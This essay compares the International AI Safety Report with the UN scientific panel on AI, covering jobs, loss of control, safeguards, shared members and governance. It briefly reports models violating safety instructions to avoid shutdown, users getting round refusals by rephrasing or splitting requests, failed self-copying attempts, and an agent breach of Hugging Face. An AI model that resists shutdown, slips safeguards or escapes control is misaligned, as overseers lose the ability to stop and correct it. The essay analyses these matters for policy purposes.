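Both reports find that AI has had little effect on total employment so far, but they also find signs of trouble for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can perform or assist. The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed. The UN Panel adds that in the United States, employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers.

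The panel contrasts this decline with a Danish study that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It calls the difference evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But the two findings cover different groups of workers as well as different countries. Bengio and colleagues cite two studies, one US and one Danish, that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Both patterns therefore appear within the United States, where there is no clear effect on total employment but a decline among some young workers. Institutions may still matter, but this comparison does not show that they do.

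The UN Panel covers much more of the wider economy. The lowest forecast it collects is that AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The highest is a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, and advises caution about layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Both groups say they cannot predict the long-term effect on jobs.

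### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. For example, models could not reliably copy themselves to new computers because they failed at steps such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. Some experts called loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others considered human extinction possible.

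The UN Panel is more worried about loss of control and less precise about it. It writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory cases in which models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It says the risk grows significantly as people give agents more autonomy. It never states whether current systems could cause a loss of control, and it does not report the views of experts who find the idea implausible. This omission is notable because the Panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement.

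The UN Panel had newer evidence on hacking, a skill that could help an AI system resist attempts to stop it. On CyberGym, a test in which agents must reproduce known software flaws, the best models succeeded 83.1% of the time in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. But the panel presents this under cybersecurity and does not work out what it implies for loss of control. It cites only one paper, from 2015, for its claim that reliable methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. That paper cannot show the state of research in 2026, though the claim is consistent with the Safety Report, which calls the alignment of AI systems with human intentions an open scientific problem.

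Inconsistencies in the UN report also show how quickly the members had to write it. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives the figure as roughly 60% of US employment and the starting year as 1940. The UN report states in one place that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections and in another that experts contest the role of AI in recent cases. The Safety Report has slips too. It gives the length of the longest tasks that agents complete with 80% success as 30 minutes in one section and 25 in another.

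### What only one report treats at length

Languages are a good example of the UN Panel's wider scope. The International AI Safety Report gives them a paragraph, which includes a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% about Ethiopia. The UN Panel returns to the subject throughout its report. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The panel estimates that over 1,000 more languages already have the social and digital foundations needed for inclusion. It also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

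Only the UN Panel's report discusses children's rights as a subject in its own right. According to the Panel, people have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexual deepfakes. Its report also examines AI toys, and chatbots that encouraged suicidal users. The Safety Report covers AI companions, but mainly as a question of human autonomy.

The UN Panel's pages on development explain why access to AI often fails to produce benefits. In India, an AI system helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The programme worked because an existing care network could treat the patients it identified. An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows how much design matters. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without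 one, and those with a tutor that offered guided hints did 127% better. When students were later tested without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one, and the guided tutor reduced this harm.

Both reports discuss AI's energy use, but for different reasons. The International AI Safety Report covers electricity because a shortage could slow AI progress, and it estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The UN Panel's report treats energy use as an environmental harm, along with water consumption, emissions, mining and electronic waste.

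Risk management is the main topic that only the Safety Report covers. Its 50-page chapter on the subject is longer than the UN Panel's entire text, excluding front matter and references. The chapter covers company practices, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways for society to withstand failures. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most of these efforts remain voluntary.

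The International AI Safety Report also explains how safeguards work and where they fail. Developers can remove dangerous material from training data, train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor the reasoning it writes out before it answers. No single measure is reliable. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and anyone who downloads a model can remove some of its protections. Developers therefore combine several measures so that one may catch what another misses, an approach called "defence-in-depth".

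The UN Panel covers this subject in a few pages. It recommends tests that run models in realistic environments, research into their internal workings, and monitoring after release. It also counts more than 40 types of governance instruments and notes that few of them measure real-world effectiveness. This warning is useful to governments but does little to help a regulator choose between safeguards.

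Both reports say they do not prescribe policy, but the UN Panel's comes closer to doing so. It says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change is to regulate the design of persuasive systems as well as the content they produce. It also describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for developers, states and scientists to talk. The International AI Safety Report usually describes trade-offs without recommending a policy. For example, it describes the choice between restricting access to downloadable biological tools and supporting beneficial research, but recommends neither.

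### The "evidence dilemma" and other borrowing

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the Safety Report. It appeared in the first full edition in January 2025, before the UN Panel existed, and Bengio and colleagues made it a central theme of the 2026 edition. The UN Panel uses it in its executive summary, its discussion of testing and its governance chapter, but credits the Safety Report only in the governance chapter.

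The UN Panel's version has a slightly different meaning and makes a stronger case for early action. The International AI Safety Report gives equal weight to the dangers of acting too early and of waiting too long. The UN Panel emphasises the danger of waiting, since the evidence may arrive too late to use. It mentions that governments may have to act without enough evidence, but not that their measures could do harm.

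The UN Panel's reference list contains the 2026 Safety Report twice, as numbers 10 and 21, because one entry points to the report's website and the other to a copy in an online archive. Number 229 is the first Key Update. The panel cites these three entries eight times in all, for the following claims:

- New training methods and more computing power at the time of use are driving progress.
- AI systems won gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had expected.
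- Without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers.
- Concerns about alignment arise where AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values.
- Policymakers face an evidence dilemma.
- Existing governance instruments are fragmented, concentrated in companies and insufficient.
- People could use open models for malicious purposes, such as generating malware.
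- Advanced models could help private actors to spread biological threats.

The UN Panel cites only the Safety Report for seven of the eight claims. For the eighth, about malware, it also cites a report by Anthropic. Several of the claims frame or judge a problem, and few report a measurement. The panel takes most of its figures directly from the original studies. It therefore draws little material from the Safety Report, but that material concerns some of the panel's main arguments about governance.

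At least one of the UN Panel's citations seems not to fully support the claim it is attached to, that existing governance is insufficient. The cited summary by Bengio and colleagues describes risk management as a field at an early stage and largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law, but it does not call existing governance insufficient. That judgement may be fair, but it appears to be the Panel's own.

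The UN Panel never names the Safety Report in its main text, so readers have to search the reference list to discover any of this. It mentions other assessments only as a group and describes them as valuable but limited by geography, the perspective of one sector or a lack of continuity. The Safety Report names the UN Panel in its foreword and in the description of its scope.

### Key Updates and the first thematic brief

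Each of the two Key Updates covered developments across a broad field, and together they revisited the main themes of the full report.

The UN Panel's first thematic brief is narrower because it assesses a single event, the Hugging Face breach. Such a brief can tell governments what experts make of an incident while officials are still deciding how to respond. But it depends on what investigators know at the time, whereas a Key Update can compare many studies and leave out those that look weak.

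The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with loss of control, one of the Safety Report's central subjects. The panel had left room for urgent issues, but this subject was a departure from the plans in its Preliminary Report. The examples of future briefs given there were the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, along with sectors such as space, courts and financial markets. Most of these subjects lie outside the Safety Report's present scope.

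The Safety Report's team is not known to have published anything on the breach, so governments that want an assessment from either body have only the UN Panel's.

The brief's warning about more capable agents does not contradict the Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. But that judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, months before the breach, and governments should now read the report with that in mind.

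## Who works on both, and are they still two independent opinions?

Five of the UN Panel's 40 members have also contributed to the Safety Report. This small overlap matters more because one of the five, Yoshua Bengio, has led both groups. The other 35 members have no listed role in the Safety Report, and Bengio is the only person who was on the writing teams of both 2026 publications. Even so, the two groups do not provide two fully independent opinions on the risks they both cover, mainly because they rely on much of the same research.

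### How many people they share

Five of the 40 names in the UN's *Panel Members* also appear in the contributor lists of the Safety Report's three main editions. Each person's institution or field also fits, so these are not coincidences of name. The comparison covers the chair, government nominees, writers, senior advisers and individual reviewers, but leaves out the two Key Updates.

| UN Panel member | Interim edition, 2024 | First full edition, 2025 | Second full edition, 2026 |
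|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Balaraman Ravindran (India) | Government nominee | Government nominee | Government nominee |
| Hoda Heidari (Iran) | Writer | Writer | No role |
| Teresa Ludermir (Brazil) | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Bernhard Schölkopf (Germany) | No role | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |

The overlap has stayed about the same size across editions. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), counted 75 contributing experts, including four of the five. The UK government credited 96 experts in 2025, including all five. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues list 92 authors, including all of the five except Heidari.

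Counting by role shows where the overlap lies.

| Role in the Safety Report | UN Panel members who have held it | Share of the UN Panel | Overlap in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 2.5% | 1 of 1 |
| Nominee of a government or international organisation | 1 | 2.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Writer, other than the chair | 1 | 2.5% | 0 of 33 |
| Senior adviser | 2 | 5% | 2 of 24 |
| Individual reviewer | 0 | 0% | 0 of 71 |
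| Any role | 5 | 12.5% | |

The 2026 author list does not label roles, but Ravindran's name appears in an alphabetical sequence with the other nominees, and the UK government still listed him as India's nominee in July 2025.

The true overlap could be somewhat larger, because companies and civil society groups review drafts of the Safety Report as organisations, and the public lists do not show which of their staff took part. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and each employs a member of the UN Panel (Joëlle Barral, Maximilian Nickel and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse). Lelapa AI, which UN Panel member Vukosi Marivate co-founded, reviewed the 2025 edition. If all four members had commented personally, the overlap would rise to nine members, or 22.5%, but there is no evidence that any of them did.

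Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the members were people "who had never worked together", according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing on the Independent* (2026). That was probably true of most of them, but four had contributed to the same report two years earlier, and Bengio and Schölkopf had co-written a 2021 machine learning paper that the Preliminary Report cites.

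### Ravindran's and Gill's double roles

Ravindran heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. India nominated him for the Safety Report, which he can only advise on. He serves on the UN Panel in a personal capacity and has more influence over its text, as one of 40 authors. His views may be the same in both roles, but the Indian government has no formal authority over what he writes for the UN.

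The count leaves out Amandeep Singh Gill because he is not one of the 40. He was the UN's nominee to the interim edition and both full editions of the Safety Report, and he also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. He was therefore advising on the 2026 edition for the UN while the UN was recruiting members for its own assessment.

This gives Gill an unusually good view of both projects but little control over the content of either. His position affects whether the two groups know each other's plans more than it affects whether they reach their conclusions independently.

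### Drafting staff

The two bodies have no known drafting staff in common. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three drafting assistants, Jiaee Cheong, Kevin Kohler and Max Springer. Neither they nor the nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies are on any contributor list for the Safety Report. None of the 14 people in the Safety Report's 2026 secretariat is on the UN Panel's staff list.

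Mila, which supplies five of those 14 people, is a possible exception. The UN Panel credits no Mila staff, but Mila writes in its announcement of the Preliminary Report that "several members of the Mila community" also contributed. It doesn't name them or describe their work. They might be researchers who checked a passage for Bengio, or might include people who work on the Safety Report.

The two groups are also linked through employers and co-authors. Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. So is Qinghua Lu, a UN Panel member who spoke for the Panel about its brief on the Hugging Face breach. The Preliminary Report cites a 2026 paper by Zhu and Lu on how to verify AI systems. Two people who develop an approach together are likely to overlook the same flaws in it, though colleagues can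 still disagree.

### Bengio's two posts

Bengio chaired the latest edition of the Safety Report, and there is no known announcement that he has stepped down or been replaced. It is less clear whether he still holds an appointment. The UK's temporary arrangement kept him as chair for 2025, he then saw the 2026 edition through to publication, and no further edition is known to be in preparation. As of December 2026, he is most accurately described as the Safety Report's most recent chair.

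He took on the UN post soon after that edition came out. On 20 February 2026, at a session about the Safety Report, he promised to keep supporting independent assessments of this kind, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Eleven days later, the UN Panel's members elected him and Ressa co-chairs at their first meeting. In its account of the election, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no vote count and names no other candidates.

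Bengio is not known to have publicly discussed what it means to hold both posts. His closest comment, written before he became co-chair, is in the foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, where he explains that a narrower scope helps the report complement the UN Panel. He did not mention the Safety Report in his opening statements to the General Assembly in June or to reporters on 1 July. According to the UN transcript of the July briefing, he told reporters that governments face "what has been called an evidence dilemma", but did not add that his own report had made the phrase a central theme.

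The UN does not mention the connection in its biography of Bengio either. It lists his professorship in Montreal, his Turing Award, Mila, and LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation that he helps to lead. The omission is odd, because leading three editions of an international assessment is surely his most relevant experience for the job. A diplomat who relies on the UN's page would not learn that he also led the International AI Safety Report.

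Bengio has very different powers in the two posts. Bengio and colleagues state that the Safety Report's chair "has ultimate responsibility for it" and oversaw its development from beginning to end. At the UN, Bengio co-chairs the panel with a journalist who specializes in disinformation, and its 40 members must reach broad agreement.

The UN Panel's working methods dilute Bengio's influence further, because a co-chair could steer the process but would find it hard to dictate. By his own account to the UN, the members divided the subject among seven working groups and ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At a retreat in Madrid in April, the members also set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working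 group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Any member could attend its weekly meetings.

Ressa similarly told the General Assembly that forty scientists "build toward the center" and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, one member's strong views should count for less in the UN text than in a report where that person has the final say. But the other members may still defer to Bengio, even though they are formally his equals, because few of them have his standing in AI research and none had led an assessment of AI on this scale.

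### Signs of his influence

Two examples show ideas from the Safety Report reaching the UN through Bengio, and both also show the limits of his control.

The first concerns loss of control. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face breach in September, Bengio described the danger using three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Safety Report had used nearly the same three in February. But the UN brief defines loss of control more broadly, requiring only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An incident could therefore meet the UN definition and fall well short of the Safety Report's, so the two reports may agree less than they appear to when both warn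 about "loss of control."

The other example is how Bengio described the future at the July briefing. He said AI progress could take several paths, from a plateau to a sharp acceleration as AI systems do more of the research, which resembles the Safety Report's scenarios for 2030. He told reporters that the Preliminary Report "really hammers" this uncertainty, yet it describes only one path. He evidently drew on the Safety Report's thinking at the UN briefing, but the UN report does not include it in the same form.

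The two texts also differ in tone, which is hard to explain if Bengio dominated both. The UN Panel expressed more alarm about loss of control than the Safety Report did, although Bengio had far more authority over the Safety Report. The Panel's newer evidence may explain some of the difference. Other Panel members may also have been more worried than Bengio, or the Safety Report's reviewers may have insisted on more cautious wording.

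### Arguments for sharing experts

Experts who work on both reports save time at the start. According to Ressa, the UN Panel's members wrote the Preliminary Report in about a month and a half. Bengio had already led one interim report to a tight deadline, so he knew how long reviews take and where experts tend to get stuck. It is impossible to say how much time this saved, but a panel of only newcomers would have had to learn these things under the same deadline.

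People who work on both can also pass on unpublished knowledge, such as which studies reviewers criticized and which claims the writers dropped for lack of evidence. A member who remembers why an earlier team rejected a paper can stop a new team from relying on it. Ludermir and Schölkopf commented on drafts of the 2026 edition only months before they began work at the UN.

The evidence that this happened is mixed, though, because some of the Safety Report's most useful practices did not reach the UN. The Preliminary Report had no known round of outside review, and it does not mark company studies as the Safety Report does, although adding the marks would have taken little effort. Either five members with experience of the Safety Report were too few to bring its procedures with them, or the other members preferred something else.

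A third benefit is that shared members can spot contradictions before publication. If two international reports gave different figures for the same thing, companies and governments could quote whichever suited them. A person who knows both texts can ask whether a difference reflects new evidence or a mistake. Even so, the reports still differ on whether energy shortages are slowing AI, and they explain the labour market studies differently. Bengio is the person most likely to have noticed. He may have decided it was not his place to make the UN's experts agree with his earlier report, which would be to his credit.

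### Arguments against

The main objection is that one person's judgement influences both assessments. A chair decides what counts as a serious risk, whom to consult and when to end a dispute. If Bengio overestimates the danger of AI agents, or underestimates a less visible harm, both bodies are more likely to make the same mistake. He told reporters in July that he also takes part in policy debates outside the panel, and argued at the same briefing that the UN Panel should keep to the science because mixing evidence with people's preferences distorts the evidence. That is a sensible rule for an institution, but it is harder for an individual to follow, particularly one who also advocates for policies elsewhere.

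Overlap also ties the two bodies' reputations together. If critics persuaded some governments that Bengio was biased, those governments could dismiss both reports for the same reason. If the bodies had separate leaders, each report could lend some support to the other.

Experts also have limited time. Most UN Panel members had two or three meetings a week as the July deadline approached. As far as is known, nobody has yet had to produce both assessments at once. That would change if the Safety Report's team prepared an edition for the 2027 Geneva summit while the UN Panel was writing its first comprehensive report. Ravindran, Ludermir and Schölkopf would need to comment on one report while helping to write the other, which is manageable, but Bengio would have to lead both.

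No named critic of the UN Panel is known to have objected to Bengio's two posts, and he is not known to have defended them in public. Oweke mentions him only as the panel's co-chair and a Turing Award winner, and Ahmed is concerned with the panel's links to donors. The objection is still fair, and disclosure would partly answer it. Tucker and colleagues want full declarations of interests published, and Bengio's would presumably include his role in the Safety Report.

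### Why their agreement counts for less

When two reports reach the same conclusion, the second adds less confirmation if the two groups are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two equally reliable groups estimate the same quantity, such as how many months it takes for the length of tasks that AI agents can finish to double. Let σ² be the variance of each group's error and r the correlation between the two errors. If a reader averages the estimates, the variance of the average's error is σ²(1 + r)/2. The average of n fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the number of independent estimates that the pair is worth:

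n = 2/(1 + r)

The table shows the result for four values of r. The last column assumes that each group alone has a typical error of 10 units.

| Correlation of errors, r | Equivalent number of independent estimates | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

One interpretation of r is the share of each group's error variance that comes from shared causes, such as a flawed study that both groups rely on. If r is 0.5, the second report adds a third of an independent estimate. If r is 0.8, it adds about a ninth.

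These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured r for the Safety Report and the UN Panel. Measuring it would require many estimates from both groups that researchers could later check, and the two have been publishing at the same time for less than a year. The formula also assumes that the groups are equally reliable and that they estimate numbers. Most of their conclusions are verbal judgements, so the formula is at best a rough guide to them.

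The two bodies' opinions would still be correlated if they had no members in common. Both take their figures for the length of agents' tasks from METR, so if METR's tasks are unlike real work, both sets of figures share that flaw. The UN Panel's economics chapter also draws on economists who contributed to the Safety Report. Its lowest forecast of productivity growth comes from Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to the Safety Report. Its scenario of full automation comes from a paper co-written by Anton Korinek, and its figure on new types of jobs comes from a paper led by David Autor. Korinek and Autor both reviewed the 2026 Safety Report informally. None of these economists is on the UN Panel, but both groups can draw on their work and views.

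The correlation r must also vary a great deal by subject. When the UN Panel supports a claim only by citing the Safety Report, the two are practically a single source. It should be lower where the UN Panel had newer data, as it did on hacking, or where its members read the same result differently. The Safety Report has too little on children's rights or farming to offer a second opinion on them.

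Disagreement between overlapping groups is more informative than disagreement between separate ones. The typical gap between two estimates is √(2(1 − r)) times the typical error of one, where r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, that is 1.41 times, so a gap as large as one group's typical error would be unremarkable. At r = 0.8 it is 0.63 times, and the same gap would be fairly surprising. A minister who reads both reports should therefore pay most attention to where they differ. The dispute over whether energy shortages are slowing AI may come down to one weak source, but it is a better reason to ask for advice than another page where both groups cite METR.

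## How do the two coordinate, and what do they compete for?

The two assessments have very few official ties. The UN nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, and the Safety Report's team narrowed its subject partly to leave room for the UN Panel. Neither body's description of how it works mentions an agreement with the other. Governments mostly support both. Of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, 20 have a national on the UN Panel. The two compete more for audiences than for government support, because each depends on its own series of meetings, and in 2027 those meetings will be weeks apart.

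### What the UN Panel says about other assessments

In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its position among AI initiatives as "distinct and complementary". It promises not to replace or duplicate national and regional work, but makes no such promise about other international assessments. It refers readers to *Governing AI for Humanity* for an account of how it fits among existing efforts. That report was published in September 2024, four months before the first full edition of the Safety Report, so its overview of the field lacks most of the work a reader would now look for.

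The Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report more in mandate and audience than in subject matter, since the Panel's Preliminary Report covers every risk in the 2026 Safety Report.

The UN's claims to be first are bolder in its publicity than in the Panel's own text. The most careful version is in the Preliminary Report, which calls the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. That is accurate, because the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which published a brief on AI deception in March 2026, advises the Secretary-General on all the sciences. But the Preliminary Report also repeats the FAQ's claim that the Panel is the first global scientific body on AI.

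António Guterres used the words "fully independent" when he introduced the Panel's report on 1 July, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Independence does not set the Panel apart, because the Safety Report's writers also had full discretion over their text. The headline of UN News' *‘The science is here’* calls the Panel's report itself the "first global AI assessment". This claim is the hardest to defend, because Bengio's international team had by then published two full editions of the Safety Report, with advisers from every inhabited continent.

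The Preliminary Report complains more specifically that other assessments are limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". Panel members may have had other publications in mind, but the Safety Report most resembles their own work, so it is fair to test each criticism against it.

The point about geography is partly right. The Safety Report's mandate doesn't confine it to one region, but nearly all of the 33 writers who list an employer work for one in Europe or North America. Three African countries nominated advisers to the report, while the UN Panel has members from eight African countries.

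The Panel members' point about sectors doesn't fit the Safety Report well, because the report covers general-purpose AI wherever people use it. If they meant the subjects the report dropped in 2026, they were criticizing a gap that its team had left partly for the Panel's benefit.

The criticism about continuity was weak in July 2026, five months after the latest edition. But the International AI Safety Report had promised in its release for the second Key Update to "continually provide" decision-makers with updates, so the criticism has grown stronger with each month without one.

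### What the Safety Report's side says about the UN Panel

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is narrower in scope than the UN Panel's work and names the Panel as one of the efforts it should complement. The two groups can't have negotiated much over this, because the Panel first met a month after the report came out.

Bengio's team settled the Safety Report's scope before the Panel's 40 members were appointed, so there was nobody who could agree on the Panel's behalf to leave any subject to the Report. The team could read the General Assembly's resolution and talk to UN officials, but it had to guess what the members would want to write about. Once appointed, the members covered their full mandate.

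Bengio also makes a large claim for the Safety Report, calling it in his foreword the most rigorous assessment of AI capabilities and risks available. A month later he became co-chair of the UN Panel, which the UN calls the first of its kind. Both descriptions can be true, but they give a government little help in deciding which report to read first.

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, does not mention the UN Panel. He promises to strengthen international partnerships and research institutions, but names only the UK's AI Security Institute. He also looks ahead to the summit in India, where the organisers were to showcase the report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, does not mention the Panel either. The ministers may have left it out because it had yet to start work, although the General Assembly had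 created it more than five months earlier and both ministers wrote about international cooperation.

Mila, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, responded most warmly to the UN's Preliminary Report, presenting it as an illustration of Mila's own commitment to scientific rigour for the common good. Mila's founder had co-chaired the work, so it had an obvious reason to be pleased.

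### Formal and informal links

| Possible link | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| A seat in the other's process | The UN nominates one adviser to the Safety Report; the Safety Report has no seat at the UN Panel |
| A division of subjects | The Safety Report's team narrowed its scope; the UN Panel made no matching commitment |
| Use of each other's work | The UN Panel cites the Safety Report and its first Key Update |
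| Shared people | Bengio, four other Panel members and the head of the Panel's secretariat |
| Staff | Members of the Mila community contributed to the Preliminary Report |
| Memorandum, observer status, exchange of drafts, joint events or agreed calendar | Neither body mentions any of these when it describes how it works |

The only formal link between the two is the UN's seat on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. This link is weaker than it looks because the seat belongs to the UN as an organisation, which already had a nominee before the UN Panel existed. The seat lets the UN see the Safety Report early, but this helps the UN Panel mainly because Amandeep Singh Gill, who holds the seat, also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

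No arrangement gives the Safety Report's team similar access to the UN Panel's drafts. The General Assembly's resolution lets Panel members consult outside experts informally, so they could send a chapter to the Safety Report's writers without asking any government for permission. The Panel calls its Preliminary Report a foundation for wider consultation, but its members are not known to have shared draft chapters of it with those writers.

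In practice, Bengio probably does most of the coordination mentally, since he knows what both groups have written and why. This is quick and takes little effort, but other people cannot inspect it, and it would end if he left either post.

Because nobody has agreed who covers what, the two bodies can end up covering the same subject. The UN Panel chose loss of control, a central subject of the Safety Report, for its first thematic brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned that choice in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why, of all possible incidents, the Panel had started with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and why it had treated the breach as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the brief presents a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects established tools such as corporate liability.

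This criticism is right about the brief's emphasis but leaves out part of what the Panel said. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and that aviation and medicine offer useful models for incident reporting and independent scrutiny. But its members use their strongest language about agents that adopt their own goals, which they call the graver concern. They also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, an argument that has obvious appeal at the UN.

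The brief also took time that the members could have spent on child safety or the environment, two subjects that the Safety Report largely leaves to others.

### Which governments support which assessment?

The General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025, but it was divided over the appointments. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the Secretary-General's list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegation objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence.

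The 117 votes are about four times the number of countries that nominate advisers to the Safety Report, but the two figures measure different kinds of support. Voting takes little effort, whereas a nominee has to read drafts and send comments, so the 29 nominating countries have each put some work into the Safety Report. Many of the 117 countries were never invited to nominate an adviser.

Nationality gives another rough comparison. The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries. Seventeen of these, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and the United States, have no nominee of their own at the Safety Report. Five others (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Latvia and Poland) are represented there indirectly, through the EU's nominee. Nine countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, the Netherlands and Switzerland, nominate advisers to the Safety Report but have no national on the Panel.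 Having a national on the Panel does not imply government support, as the American case shows.

**The United States** has distanced itself from both. It had a nominee for the first full edition of the Safety Report but none for the second, and it voted against the UN Panel. Having no nominee is a less public step than voting against a panel, and the two decisions may have had different motives. Two Americans still sit on the UN Panel, because its members do not represent governments.

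*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level in the Global Dialogue, the meeting that received the Panel's report. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The US government had put more effort into its own Pax Silica summit, held in Washington ten days earlier. That summit mainly concerned supply chains for chips and minerals, but the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

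The Safety Report has nevertheless had some influence inside the United States. California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on it. Policy specialists discussed those rules at a closed meeting in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues also summarise.

**China** has a nominee at the Safety Report and two nationals on the UN Panel. Participants in the same meeting said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. They spoke anonymously and the summary does not name the laws, so the claim still needs to be verified. If it is correct, the report's categories have entered the law of a country that often has difficult relations with Britain, the report's sponsor.

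China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July. The organisation is meant to help countries develop and use AI, and has not announced a scientific assessment. It competes more with the UN for diplomats' attention than with either report for readers.

**The European Union** has a nominee at the Safety Report, separate from those of member countries such as France and Germany. At the Global Dialogue, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Both bodies could claim to supply such a baseline. Given the setting, Viola was presumably endorsing the UN Panel, but his argument is consistent with the EU staying in the Safety Report.

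The United Kingdom created the Safety Report and still hosts its secretariat, so it has the most to lose if governments come to treat the UN Panel's work as the standard assessment. Sonia Livingstone, a British national, sits on the Panel, but the UK is not among the Panel's listed donors. Only three governments are, so the UK's absence is weak evidence that it lacks enthusiasm for the Panel.

**India** has close ties to both. It hosted the summit that received the 2026 Safety Report, and its nominee, Balaraman Ravindran, also sits on the UN Panel. In his foreword to the Safety Report, Vaishnaw links safety to inclusion and asks for fair access to computing power and data. The UN Panel covers inclusion and access more fully than the Safety Report does.

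**Developing countries** as a group had sought a larger role for states in the UN Panel. The preparations for the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, give a clearer idea of what they want from an assessment. Governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that AI requires, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking covers all governments, including rich ones, but it matches Bengio's account of his meeting with the General Assembly on 19 June. According to the United Nations, he told reporters that member states had asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and sovereignty.

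The Safety Report had dropped many of these topics a few months earlier. A finance ministry in a country with little computing power may therefore have a practical reason to prefer the UN Panel, whatever it thinks of the Safety Report's science. A regulator deciding which tests to require from a developer prefers the Safety Report.

None of these governments cited one assessment as a reason to discount the other in the votes, forewords and speeches described above, though doing so would be easy. A government could argue for delaying rules on AI agents by quoting the Safety Report's February 2026 judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, or for speeding them up by quoting the UN Panel's September brief.

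The specialists at the July meeting, by contrast, saw international discussions of AI risk converging, and attributed this partly to concerns that the two reports share, including jobs, biosecurity, deepfakes and cyberattacks. They may have given this agreement too much weight, since both reports rely on much of the same research.

### Money, reviewers and the press

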